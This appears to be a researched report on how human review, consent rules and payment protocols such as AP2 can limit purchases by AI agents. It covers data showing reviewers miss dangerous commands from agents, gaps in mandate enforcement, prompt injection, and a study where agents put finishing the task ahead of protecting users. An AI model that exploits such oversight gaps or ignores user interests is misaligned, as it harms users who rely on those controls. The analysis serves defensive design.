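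Other exemptions have no such limit on the amount. Payers can add a supplier to a list of trusted beneficiaries, a step that requires authentication, and the provider may then skip authentication for later payments to that supplier. The provider may also skip it for repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee. Companies can use dedicated payment processes without strong customer authentication if the authorities are satisfied that these are at least as secure. For example, the laptop agent's €45,000 payment at 02:01 could go through under the trusted supplier exemption without anyone entering a code.

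Providers may also skip the check for payments they consider low-risk. To do so, they must keep fraud rates below set levels, respect a maximum amount, and look for warning signs such as abnormal spending or an unusual location. This is a legal version of a threshold based on normal behaviour, but it is designed to detect fraud, so it may not flag a payment that the firm's own agent makes to a genuine supplier, even if the agent ordered the wrong quantity.

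Providers don't have to apply any of these exemptions, so a bank may still ask for authentication. But it would ask only when the agent pays, a minute after ordering the laptops.

A new Payment Services Regulation will replace part of this system. Zammit and Savona write that the agreed text keeps multi-factor authentication and clarifies the exemptions for small amounts, trusted payees and low-risk payments. According to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR Final Compromise Texts Published*, the text also clarifies when authentication applies to payments that a merchant initiates, such as a subscription charge. DLA Piper (2026) reports that providers will have to offer customers spending limits and ways to block payments. The payment system could then enforce a customer's own threshold even if the agent failed to apply it.

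The Regulation is not yet law. The Council adopted its position in late October 2026, and the European Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December. Most provisions apply 21 months after the Regulation enters into force. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), they are expected to start applying between November 2028 and January 2029. The present thresholds remain in place until then.

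### What "high-impact" means in the United States and South Korea

In the United States, the term "high-impact AI" comes from memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued to federal agencies in April 2025. Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025) quotes the definition, under which an AI system is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, privacy, access to government services, or health and safety. Mondaq's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* adds sensitive federal resources to the list. The definition doesn't depend on a sum of money, so a €45,000 purchase isn't high-impact merely because it has a large effect on a small firm's finances.

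Under this definition, an agent that orders office laptops for a federal agency would normally not be high-impact, even for a $5 million order. A system that decides whether one person gets a modest benefit could be high-impact, because it affects access to a government service. The system's output must also be a "principal basis" for the decision, so a system may fall outside the category if an official gives its output little weight among other evidence.

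*Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* lists seven minimum practices required for high-impact AI, including testing before deployment, continued monitoring, human oversight and intervention, and a way for people to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements but must publish the waiver. The OMB memorandum itself, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, also requires a plan to suspend a poorly performing high-impact system until the agency has corrected the problem. These duties apply to the agency's use of the system as a whole and don't set a dollar amount at which an individual action must wait for approval.

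South Korea's AI Basic Act uses the same term. The law and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. According to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*, the Act defines the term as systems that may significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. Bizhankook, a Korean news outlet, counts ten areas in the decree, including energy, drinking water, healthcare and employment.

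The government can add areas by presidential decree. The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, as translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), requires any added area to have a significant impact on life, physical safety and basic human rights. A large equipment budget would not meet that test by itself. What the agent buys could matter more than the price. There is a stronger case for treating an agent as high-impact if it chooses treatment chemicals for a drinking water plant than if it buys fifty laptops, even if the chemicals cost less.

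## What counts as a person's review or consent?

A firm that sets a threshold for when its agent must ask for approval also has to decide what counts as approval. Matt Robb's "always allow" setting could count as consent to every later sale, though he never meant it that way. EU consumer law requires online buyers to acknowledge that they are taking on an obligation to pay, and EU data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions. Both rules are older than today's shopping agents, and it is unclear how the consumer rule applies to them.

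### Four meanings of "review"

"Human review" can mean consent to a general plan, affirmative review of one transaction, silence during an objection window, or a check after the purchase. The table shows what a person needs in each case for the review to have any effect.

| Form of review | What the person must know | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to a general plan | What the agent may buy, how much it may spend, and the worst terms it may accept | The limits, or whether the agent may buy at all |
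| Affirmative review of one transaction | Item, quantity, seller, full price, length of the commitment, cancellation terms | Any detail of the purchase, including whether it happens |
| Silence during an objection window | The same details, the deadline, and that the order will go ahead if nobody objects | The same, but only until the deadline |
| Review after the event | What the agent bought and on what terms, from records other than its own report | Later purchases; this one only if the seller, a bank or the law allows it |

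A user can understand a budget without realising what it allows. The traveller with the $3,000 holiday budget, for example, didn't realise that it also covered nonrefundable fares. One way to test consent to a plan is to ask the user to name the worst purchase the agent could make without asking again. For the firm with the laptop agent, the correct answer is €50,000 of equipment that the firm doesn't need. A manager who answers "a few laptops too many" hasn't agreed to everything the mandate allows.

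Affirmative review covers only what the person saw. If a manager approves five laptops for €4,500 and the price rises to €4,700 before the agent orders, the agent needs a new approval. The firm can allow for small changes, say up to 2%, but then the manager has given the agent a standing mandate to spend another €90. The figures on the approval screen should come from the seller's checkout page, because the agent may get them wrong, as Operator did when it told Fowler what his eggs had cost.

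When an agent gives the user a window to object before it places an order, silence is weak evidence of consent. A user who doesn't object may be content with the order, may be asleep, or may never have opened the notification. Any consent comes from the user's earlier agreement to a plan that lets the agent go ahead unless the user vetoes the order. The objection window is also only between the user and the agent, and the seller usually doesn't know about it.

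Reviewing a purchase after the agent has made it doesn't count as consent to it. A monthly check of the agent's spending is an audit, even if the firm calls it "human approval."

### The European Law Institute's Article 6

The European Law Institute (ELI), a non-profit organisation that drafts model laws and proposes legal reforms, has written rules on when consumers should be able to step in. Its fellows adopted the Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts on 15 April 2025. The 25 articles cover AI-driven applications that consumers use in their transactions (European Law Institute, *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). Like UNCITRAL's model laws, the rules bind nobody until a legislature adopts them.

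The Model Rules distinguish the contract under which a consumer obtains the assistant from the contracts the consumer makes with its help. The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises Article 6 as requiring the assistant's supplier to implement either a confirmation model or an objection model, or to allow consumers to opt out entirely. The confirmation model corresponds to affirmative review, and the objection model to silence during a window.

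"Opt out entirely" could mean opting out of the checks or opting out of letting the assistant conclude contracts. Under the first reading, consumers give the assistant a standing mandate, and a service like Amazon's Auto Buy could continue as it is. Under the second, the assistant still searches and recommends, but consumers place the orders themselves.

According to the Institute's summary, the supplier chooses between confirmation and objection. The supplier may have a reason to prefer objection, because more purchases go through when silence counts as consent. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, warns that a business that also sells its own products, or promotes those of paying partners, may steer an agent's choices towards those products. Article 12 of the Model Rules requires suppliers to disclose possible conflicts of interest. Disclosure would help a consumer judge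 a recommendation, but it wouldn't help a consumer who missed the objection window.

At the webinar, Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, praised the Institute's contribution to legal certainty but cautioned that some obligations might be too rigid and hold back innovation. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, thought some liability provisions might burden suppliers too much. She also worried about fairness to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. Article 22 raises this problem because it limits when such behaviour binds the consumer. Article 6 seems less rigid, since it lets suppliers choose a model. It could even be too lenient if it lets them set very short windows.

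The European Law Institute is drafting model contract terms with UNCITRAL for businesses and consumers that use automated contracting. The project runs until March 2027, according to the Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*. Standard terms could set details such as the length of a window sooner than legislation could.

### Who acknowledges the obligation to pay?

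Consumers in the EU already have to acknowledge themselves that an online order obliges them to pay. Article 8(2) of the Consumer Rights Directive requires the trader to make sure they do so explicitly. Shops usually comply with a button labelled "order with obligation to pay" or "buy now". The rule protects only consumers, so it wouldn't apply to the firm's laptop order.

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the rule strictly in a 2024 case about Conny, a German debt collection company. A tenant had asked Conny online to recover excess rent from his landlords. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of online order* reports that he ticked a box accepting the terms, which set a fee of one third of any money recovered, and then clicked an order button. The button didn't mention payment, so the landlords argued that he had never validly authorised Conny. The Court held that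 the button itself must state the obligation to pay. If it doesn't, the consumer can back out of the purchase (Baldari, 2024).

When an agent presses a correctly labelled button, its click may count as the consumer's own acknowledgement of the obligation. The consumer may instead have acknowledged the obligation earlier, by giving the agent a mandate to buy. A third possibility is that nobody has acknowledged it, and the consumer must still confirm personally. Busch considers it unclear whether an agent can acknowledge the obligation on the consumer's behalf, and recommends clarifying the law to allow this.

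The agent's click arguably counts because contract law generally treats such software as its user's tool, and because the shop has labelled its button properly and may not be able to tell that software pressed it. But the label is meant to make a person notice that the next click will cost money. If Fowler had bought his eggs in the EU, even the most explicit label would have made no difference, because Operator handled the checkout and he didn't see the page.

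*Conny* makes it harder to treat the mandate as the acknowledgement. The tenant had accepted terms that included the fee moments before he ordered, but that was not enough. A permission given weeks earlier, before the agent had found a product or a price, seems even weaker. However, the button in *Conny* lacked the required words, so the Court didn't have to decide who may press a button that has them.

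Requiring consumers to confirm every order personally would end standing mandates. Busch suggests requiring renewed human confirmation only above a certain value or for certain types of product. He would also set stricter design rules for agents that buy without confirmation, since nobody is there to catch a bad decision just before the purchase.

Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says "I Agree," Who's Consenting* takes the middle position that users are bound only if the agent had authority from them and the shop followed the required steps for online contracts: information beforehand, a chance to review and correct the order, and confirmation. But a shop can offer that chance without anyone taking it. If a checkout page displays the basket for two seconds while an agent clicks through, the shop has given the agent a chance to correct the order, even if the user never saw it.

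Some agents never encounter a button because they exchange messages directly with the shop's system, through protocols such as the Agentic Commerce Protocol. Busch points out that these agents cannot comply with a rule about buttons. He proposes making consent a mandatory element of the protocols. A shop's system could then reject any order without an acknowledgement. But if the agent can fill in the acknowledgement itself, it doesn't show that a person agreed. To show that, it would have to link to a record of what the person approved and for what amount.

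The legal risk falls mainly on the shop. The UK has a similar rule, and CMS's *AI shopping agents* says the duty there falls on the trader selling the product, not directly on the agent's provider. A provider could still face a claim for unfair commercial practices if its design prevented shops from complying. The shop may lose the sale if a court finds that the consumer acknowledged nothing, even though the provider often controls what the consumer sees before an order. A cautious shop might block agents or send the consumer its own confirmation request.

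In 2023 the European Law Institute found that the main EU consumer directives needed mostly minor adjustments to accommodate digital assistants, according to its *ELI Provides Framework on the Use of Automated Decision-Making in B2C Context*. Busch helped lead that project, yet in July 2026 he listed the acknowledgement rule among the most urgent gaps in the law. Both assessments can be right, because a short amendment could remove a large uncertainty. He wants the Commission to fix this in its planned Digital Fairness Act, which he expected it to propose in the third quarter of 2026. His paper belongs to a series supported by companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which might benefit from a rule that lets agents acknowledge payment. The think tank that published it says the views are his own.

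### Decisions about other people

Laws that give people a right to human review mostly concern decisions that organisations make about them. The best-known example, Article 22 of the GDPR, covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as a refusal of credit. Where the GDPR allows such a decision, the person can generally demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

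*Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, 2022), an earlier ELI paper, develops this into a broader principle. Under Principle 10, organisations should offer human review of selected decisions that have important legal effects, have irreversible consequences, or seriously affect someone's rights or interests, but the review starts only when the affected person asks for it. Principle 9 requires reasonable oversight of the system as a whole but rules out checking every decision, because that would make automating them pointless.

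One of her examples is a ride-hailing platform that automatically disables a driver's account after a week with fewer than five rides. The driver should be able to have a person review the decision, since the cause may be a faulty phone or inaccurate data. She compares this with the Commission's 2021 proposal for a directive on platform work, which would have required the platform to give a reasoned reply within a week and to correct a decision that infringed the worker's rights, or pay compensation if correction was impossible. Under that standard, a reviewer needs access to the facts and the power to change the outcome. The word "solely" in Article 22 should be read to require the same standard, because otherwise a company could escape the rule by having someone sign off on every result without reading it.

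The order for fifty laptops falls outside both texts. The GDPR protects individuals, and the order isn't a decision about one. Under Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell's principles, the firm is the "operator", the party that controls the system and benefits from it, so it bears the consequences of the order and has nobody to ask for a review. If the agent instead removed a freelance technician from the firm's list of approved suppliers, the technician could ask the firm for human review under Principle 10, and perhaps under Article 22 if the loss of work was serious enough.

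Fowler's eggs are a harder case. He used the agent for a private purpose, which the principles exclude. But in another of her examples, a smart home system opens the sunshades and turns on the sprinklers during heavy rain, and the operator is the company that provides and controls the system. By analogy, OpenAI could be the operator and Fowler the affected person. A similar argument is possible under Article 22, since a purchase legally obliges the agent's user to pay. The argument is weaker if the agent merely carried out its user's instructions. Even if it succeeded, Fowler could demand a review only from OpenAI, because Instacart made no automated decision about him, and Instacart could refuse to cancel the sale.

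Article 6 of the Model Rules would therefore help an agent's own user more than Principle 10 or Article 22 would, because it gives that user a say before the purchase. The closest provision in the earlier paper is Principle 8, under which the affected person should be able to challenge an automated decision before it takes effect if it may cause irreversible harm.

### Groceries, a flight and an electricity contract

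Consent to a plan with an objection window works well for a weekly grocery order. Suppose a household lets its agent spend up to €100 a week, and the usual order costs €80. Affirmative review would require 52 approvals a year for nearly identical baskets. Instead, the agent could send the list on Thursday evening and order at noon on Friday unless someone objects. The household has time to remove unwanted items, and most mistakes cost little. But the agent also treats unread messages as consent, so if the family goes away for three weeks without checking them, €240 of food arrives at an empty house. The agent could reduce this risk by asking for an explicit yes after two weeks without a response.

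A non-refundable flight should get affirmative review, since a mistake in the date or the passenger's name may cost the whole fare. The traveller should see the date, name, airports, baggage allowance and total price, and be told that the ticket is non-refundable. An objection window works badly because the fare may change before it closes. Consent in advance can be enough if the plan is narrow. For example, a traveller who asks for a particular flight on 12 June, accepts a non-refundable ticket and sets a limit of €250 has made nearly every decision that a later review would cover. A request for "a cheap weekend in Lisbon" leaves most of those decisions to the agent. If the agent adds a hotel, the booking may become a package under EU travel law, which has its own rules on what the customer must be told.

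Busch expects agents to take on tasks such as switching electricity providers. Suppose an agent signs a one-year contract with estimated payments of €70 a month. A rule that requires approval only for payments above €100 would never apply, although the household has committed to about €840. The approval request should show the expected total, the minimum term and how the price may change, and the agent should wait for an explicit yes. Reviewing the first bill would be too late to prevent the commitment, because eleven payments, or about €770, would remain. If the contract renews automatically for another year, the agent should ask again before the cancellation deadline, because the original approval covered only the first year.

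## Do human reviewers catch wrong orders?

Reviewers often miss the errors they are supposed to catch, at least in the settings researchers have measured, which mostly involve software rather than shopping. One cause is automation bias, the over-reliance on machine output that Article 14 of the AI Act addresses. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms, errors of commission and errors of omission. For example, a manager makes an error of commission by approving fifty laptops because the agent proposes fifty, despite having a request for five on the desk, and an error of omission by never looking at the order because the agent raised no alarm.

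Another cause is alert fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from receiving many warnings or requests, most of them harmless. Someone who has just approved sixty orders for printer paper may approve the next request without noticing that it is for laptops.

### How people answer an agent's requests

The best field data come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Until August 2026, users had to approve each action by default, such as running a command, but they could switch to automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

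Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed as they gain experience. That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't necessarily mean that someone caught an error. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

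Stepping in late usually works for code. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though an AI model made that assessment. But the laptop order goes through at 02:00, so someone who interrupts at 02:01 is too late to stop it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to take an action. Like a low override rate, this figure doesn't show whether users catch mistakes, since most of the commands are probably harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse when a request seems worth considering.

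Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with alert fatigue.

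An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that the check had let through, so using both would have raised the total to 943.

Anthropic sells the product that contains this check and used the results to justify making it the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose files were at risk. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss, and it fits the approval data. The experiment can't show how such a check would handle an order that is harmless in itself but isn't what the user wanted. A program can recognise a command that deletes a database, but it can't check a laptop order against the firm's need for five unless someone has recorded that need.

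### Errors that look right

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested less obvious errors in an independent experiment, reported in *Looks Fine to Me*. They had 36 people complete six programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one that visibly failed the automatic checks, and one that passed the checks but broke a requirement. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee a correct program.

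Participants fixed the hidden error in 10 of 36 tasks (27.8%) in the first round. After the researchers showed them how their programs had done, participants fixed it in 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because the study had no comparison group that went without feedback.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the hidden error. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the error remained. Time spent was a better guide. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they corrected the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of that difference is the time spent fixing the error.

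The closest evidence on purchases comes from *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested 16 types of dark pattern on web agents, on people, and on people supervising an agent. Dark patterns are designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for an unwanted extra. The tasks included online checkouts, and supervisors could watch the agent, override it and let it resume.

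Supervision helped people and agents avoid more of these designs, but some still worked. Agents tended to put finishing the task ahead of protecting the user. People fell for the designs out of habit or because they took mental shortcuts, and supervising the agent narrowed their attention and added to their mental workload. A shopper following an agent through a checkout may therefore miss the same ticked box the agent missed.

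### Citigroup's 711 warnings

An expensive example of dismissed warnings, which involved no AI agent, occurred at Citigroup's London-based trading company on 2 May 2022. A trader wanted to sell US$58 million of shares. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. This created a basket of 349 stock orders worth US$444 billion. The FCA and another UK regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined the company.

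The trader checked the value. But a data feed was down, so the system multiplied the quantity by −1 instead of by the unit price of about US$7,684. The field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) identifies 65 as hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The other 646 were soft, and the trader dismissed them all with one button, without reading the whole list. One soft warning concerned the size of the entire basket but gave no figure because of the missing data.

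Hard limits of US$2 billion and 200 million shares per stock order stopped 58 orders, worth US$248 billion. A second box showed the remaining total of about US$196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Another seven orders, worth US$7 billion, failed because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday, so US$189 billion reached the trading algorithm. Automatic controls suspended most of that while the algorithm was selling. By the time the trader cancelled the rest at 09:10, it had sold US$1.4 billion of shares. Citigroup lost US$48 million. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling.

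The monitoring staff didn't stop the order either. One desk, covering for absent colleagues, didn't act on 284 alerts about large orders. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the cancellation. The trader found the error at 09:07 by looking at a separate risk system, which showed a large and growing position in the wrong direction.

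A hard limit on the value of the whole basket would have prevented the sale. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and the London desk added one of US$4 billion eleven days after the error. The laptop firm needs a similar limit on the total order, because a single €900 laptop doesn't look suspicious.

### How much of this applies to purchases?

A purchase request is usually easier to read than a computer command. A reviewer can notice an order for 50 items instead of 5 if the screen shows the quantity and they know how many the firm wanted. So reviewers may catch more wrong quantities than Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands. A wrong laptop model or an automatic renewal is more like the hidden errors in the programming study, because everything on the screen looks plausible.

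Research on credit scores or bail decisions applies less well to purchases. Software in those fields predicts what a person will do, and a reviewer can't compare the prediction with the outcome until much later, but a reviewer can compare a purchase with the request immediately. Green cites several studies in which people who went against an algorithm's advice usually did so in the wrong cases. The prediction research becomes more relevant if the agent also decides what is needed, for example by forecasting how many coats a shop will sell next winter.

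Incentives also differ, so a consumer may check a charge to their own card more carefully than a paid tester checks a command in someone else's project. An employee who approves company purchases all day is probably more like the tester.

### Can a review requirement make things worse?

Green mainly criticises the rules that rely on reviewers. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded that they depend on an ability that, according to most research, people don't have. He argues that such rules can do harm by making flawed systems seem safe enough to use, and by shifting blame from the leaders and vendors who chose the system to the employees who operate it.

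In one example, Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed its operators, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the companies were responsible for its use.

The same false sense of security could lead a firm to raise its spending limits. Suppose the laptop firm raises its cap from €5,000 to €50,000 per order because a manager now approves each one. If the manager catches one wrong order in seven, as in Anthropic's experiment, the average loss per wrong order placed at the cap rises from €5,000 to about €43,000. The firm would have been safer with the old cap and no reviewer. If a €45,000 mistake then gets through, the firm may blame the manager who clicked "approve", although someone else decided how many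 requests that manager had to read.

Regulators don't always blame the operator, however. Citigroup's trader typed the wrong number and dismissed the warnings, but regulators fined the company and criticised its missing limits, poorly designed pop-up and weak monitoring.

Green doesn't want algorithms to run unsupervised. He proposes that a government agency should first justify using an algorithm at all, with evidence that people can oversee it as the agency intends, and then submit its case to public review. A private firm has no equivalent public process, but it can test its reviewers before it relies on their approval to raise a spending limit. Green adds that even perfect oversight would legitimise systems that are unjust in themselves. This concern matters for police surveillance but has little bearing on routine purchases such as laptops.

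### What helps reviewers?

Green considers it an open empirical question how far better design and training could improve oversight. Sending fewer requests should help, judging by the fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment. But even the testers who saw the dangerous command early missed it about five times in six, so sending fewer requests isn't enough.

The size of each request also matters. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) examines how 17 software developers, 12 of them at one company, supervised their agents. The developers delegated relatively small tasks, which made the results easier to check afterwards. A firm that combines a month's purchases into one request will interrupt its manager less often, but the manager may miss the fifty laptops among two hundred other lines.

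In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important errors when they had to read a long log of an agent's steps. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster, but not necessarily find more of them. Explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more, as they did in experiments that Green cites.

He is more hopeful about asking people for their own answer before they see the machine's. A purchasing screen could ask the manager how many laptops the firm needs, then show the agent's order only if the numbers differ. The software makes the comparison, so a manager who types 5 doesn't have to notice the extra zero in an order for 50.

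Skill also helps. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests choosing reviewers who know the goods and suppliers over those who know the software. According to Green, training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it, and the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to verify the system's output.

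### Ten thousand transactions a day

A large company may not be able to review every transaction its agents make. If they make 10,000 a day and each review takes 30 seconds, a day's reviews take about 83 hours, or roughly six hours each for 14 people. At five minutes per review, the total is about 833 hours.

Reviewing a random 1% of 10,000 daily transactions takes 50 minutes, at 30 seconds for each of the 100 sampled. The other 9,900 go through without review. If ten of the day's transactions are wrong, there is about a 90% chance that the sample contains none of them.

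The table compares three ways to review that day's transactions. It assumes that reviewers catch one error in seven when they hurry, as in Anthropic's experiment, and half when they take five minutes, roughly as in the second round of the programming study. Catch rates for real purchases could be quite different.

| What people review | Time needed | Wrong transactions they see | Wrong transactions they catch |
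|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000, for 30 seconds each | 83 hours | 10 | 1.4 |
| A random 100, for five minutes each | 8 hours 20 minutes | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 100 chosen by rules that find half of the errors | 8 hours 20 minutes | 5 | 2.5 |

The third option does best because software rules first narrow the search, for instance to new payees and unusual quantities. Its result depends on how good those rules are, and reviewers who check only flagged transactions won't see what the rules miss. The company could therefore have reviewers spend part of their time checking a random sample of transactions.

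Random samples are much better at revealing a widespread fault than at catching individual errors. If a faulty update makes 5% of transactions wrong, a daily sample of 100 will contain about five errors. Even if reviewers recognise only half of the errors they see, they have a 92% chance of noticing at least one that day. They can then pause the agent before it places more orders.

To check whether sampling works, a company can plant known errors among the requests, as Anthropic did, and count how many its reviewers find. Neither Anthropic nor Dissanayake and colleagues tested sampling itself. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert, though perhaps not for long. In the programming study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between.

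Planted errors also help estimate how many real errors the sample contained. If reviewers find three of ten planted errors and two real ones, the sample probably contained about seven real errors, provided the planted ones were as hard to spot as the real ones.

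## How are spending limits enforced when nobody is present at the purchase?

Software can check every purchase against a spending limit at any hour, even if there are ten thousand a day. But if the firm with the laptop agent keeps its limits only in the agent's own settings, the supplier and the bank can't see them, so neither can refuse an order for exceeding them. Yossif (2026), in *Problem Statement*, describes this as a gap between an authorised agent and an authorised action. An agent's login proves that someone once allowed it to act, but not that this order, from this seller and at this price, is within what that person allowed.

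Payment protocols are meant to enforce spending limits in the user's absence by putting them in a signed digital record that merchants and payment providers can check. Google announced one such protocol, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. Its first version covered purchases with the user present. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes AP2's records as an intent mandate for the user's request, a cart mandate for the final basket, and a payment mandate.

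The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has only two kinds of record. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers what it may pay. Either can be closed, which ties it to one cart, or open, which sets limits for a cart that doesn't exist yet. A pair of open mandates is a standing mandate that other companies can check.

### An AP2 purchase, step by step

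If the user is present, the agent fills the cart, and the user sees the final contents and price before signing the closed mandates directly. This is per-transaction approval, which an ordinary web checkout could often provide too.

If the user will be absent, they sign the open mandates in advance. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the sequence, applied here to the order for five laptops, with the firm paying by card:

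1. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate for five laptops of one model from one supplier, and an open Payment Mandate for up to €4,500.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a wallet app, displays both to a manager, who confirms with a fingerprint. The app signs the mandates, which also name the agent's own digital key so that no other program can use them.
3. At 02:00 the agent fills a cart, and the supplier returns a signed record of its contents and price.
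4. The agent signs closed versions of both mandates with its own key, tying them to that cart.
5. The credential provider, which supplies the firm's card details, checks the payment against the open Payment Mandate and issues a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandates to the supplier, who checks the cart against the permitted items.
7. The supplier's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this cart and takes the payment. The supplier and the processor each return a signed receipt.

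If the agent put fifty laptops in the cart, the credential provider would have to refuse the €45,000 payment at step 5. Even if the payment limit were higher, the supplier would have to refuse the cart at step 6 because the quantity wouldn't match. Both checks come before the supplier completes the sale, so they can prevent the purchase as well as the payment.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* states that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, in which hidden instructions on a web page or in a message redirect an agent. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and requires the trusted surface and all the checks to run on conventional code, without a language model.

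However, one company may play several or all of these roles. In one permitted arrangement, the agent's provider also runs the trusted surface and signs the mandates with its own key. The supplier then relies on that company's assurance that the user consented.

### Which limits can a mandate contain?

To protect the user's privacy, each party sees only the part of the record it needs. The supplier sees the goods, and the payment side sees the amount, the payee and the card, so only the supplier can catch a wrong quantity before the sale. The supplier may be tempted to accept a larger order, but anyone who repeats the check in a dispute would find the mismatch.

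The limits are optional. If the firm names only its regular supplier and a maximum of €50,000, the order for fifty laptops passes every check. To limit the quantity, the mandate has to list acceptable products by their identification numbers. This works for a firm that knows which laptop it wants, but it is harder for someone who wants two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000, an example from the documentation. The specification has no limit for closeness to a stage, so the agent would have to list every acceptable seat.

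A developer can define new kinds of limit, but AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires merchants and payment providers to treat any limit they don't recognise as failed. They can then report an "unresolved constraint", which can bring the user back to approve the final cart. The merchant can't check one of the user's wishes if the agent leaves it out of the mandate.

For repeated purchases, AP2's *Payment Mandate* adds a total budget and a frequency, such as monthly for up to twelve payments. To apply the budget, someone has to add up the earlier payments. If a mandate with a €10,000 budget lists two cards from different providers, and each provider counts only the payments it handles, the agent could place two €4,500 orders with each card and spend €18,000.

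Duplicate orders are another weak point. An agent is not allowed to use the same open mandate for a second cart unless it has received a rejection for the first, but the credential provider and the card network don't have to refuse duplicates. If a fault makes the agent place the order for five laptops ten times, the main safeguard is the conventional part of the agent's own software.

The specification is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but its example gives the maximum as 100.50. If the firm wrote €4,500 as 450000 and a provider read the number as euros, the limit would be €450,000.

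### How quickly can a user withdraw a mandate?

AP2 describes no step in which a merchant or payment provider checks whether the user has withdrawn an open mandate. The documentation recommends, but doesn't require, that the agent's software let users manage their active mandates. Suppose the manager cancels in the app at 01:45. If the software deletes the mandate, the agent can't order at 02:00, but if the software fails to delete it, the supplier has no reason to refuse the order.

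An expiry date on a mandate works even if the agent's software fails. AP2 makes the date optional but recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task, and the sample mandates last one hour. A standing mandate often needs much longer. Requests in Amazon's Auto Buy, for example, wait up to six months for a price to drop, and a mandate that lasted that long would leave the user dependent on the agent's software throughout.

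BIAN, a banking industry network, criticised the first version of AP2 on similar grounds. According to BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, payment processors relied on a fixed list of trusted agents, so removing one required a manual update at every processor. BIAN also objected that a user couldn't permit "only laptops, under £2,000, for the London office". Version 0.2 mostly resolves the second objection by letting a mandate name products and amounts. The first still partly applies because of the missing withdrawal check. BIAN has an interest in finding gaps because it offers its own protocol as the remedy.

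### Tokens for a single checkout

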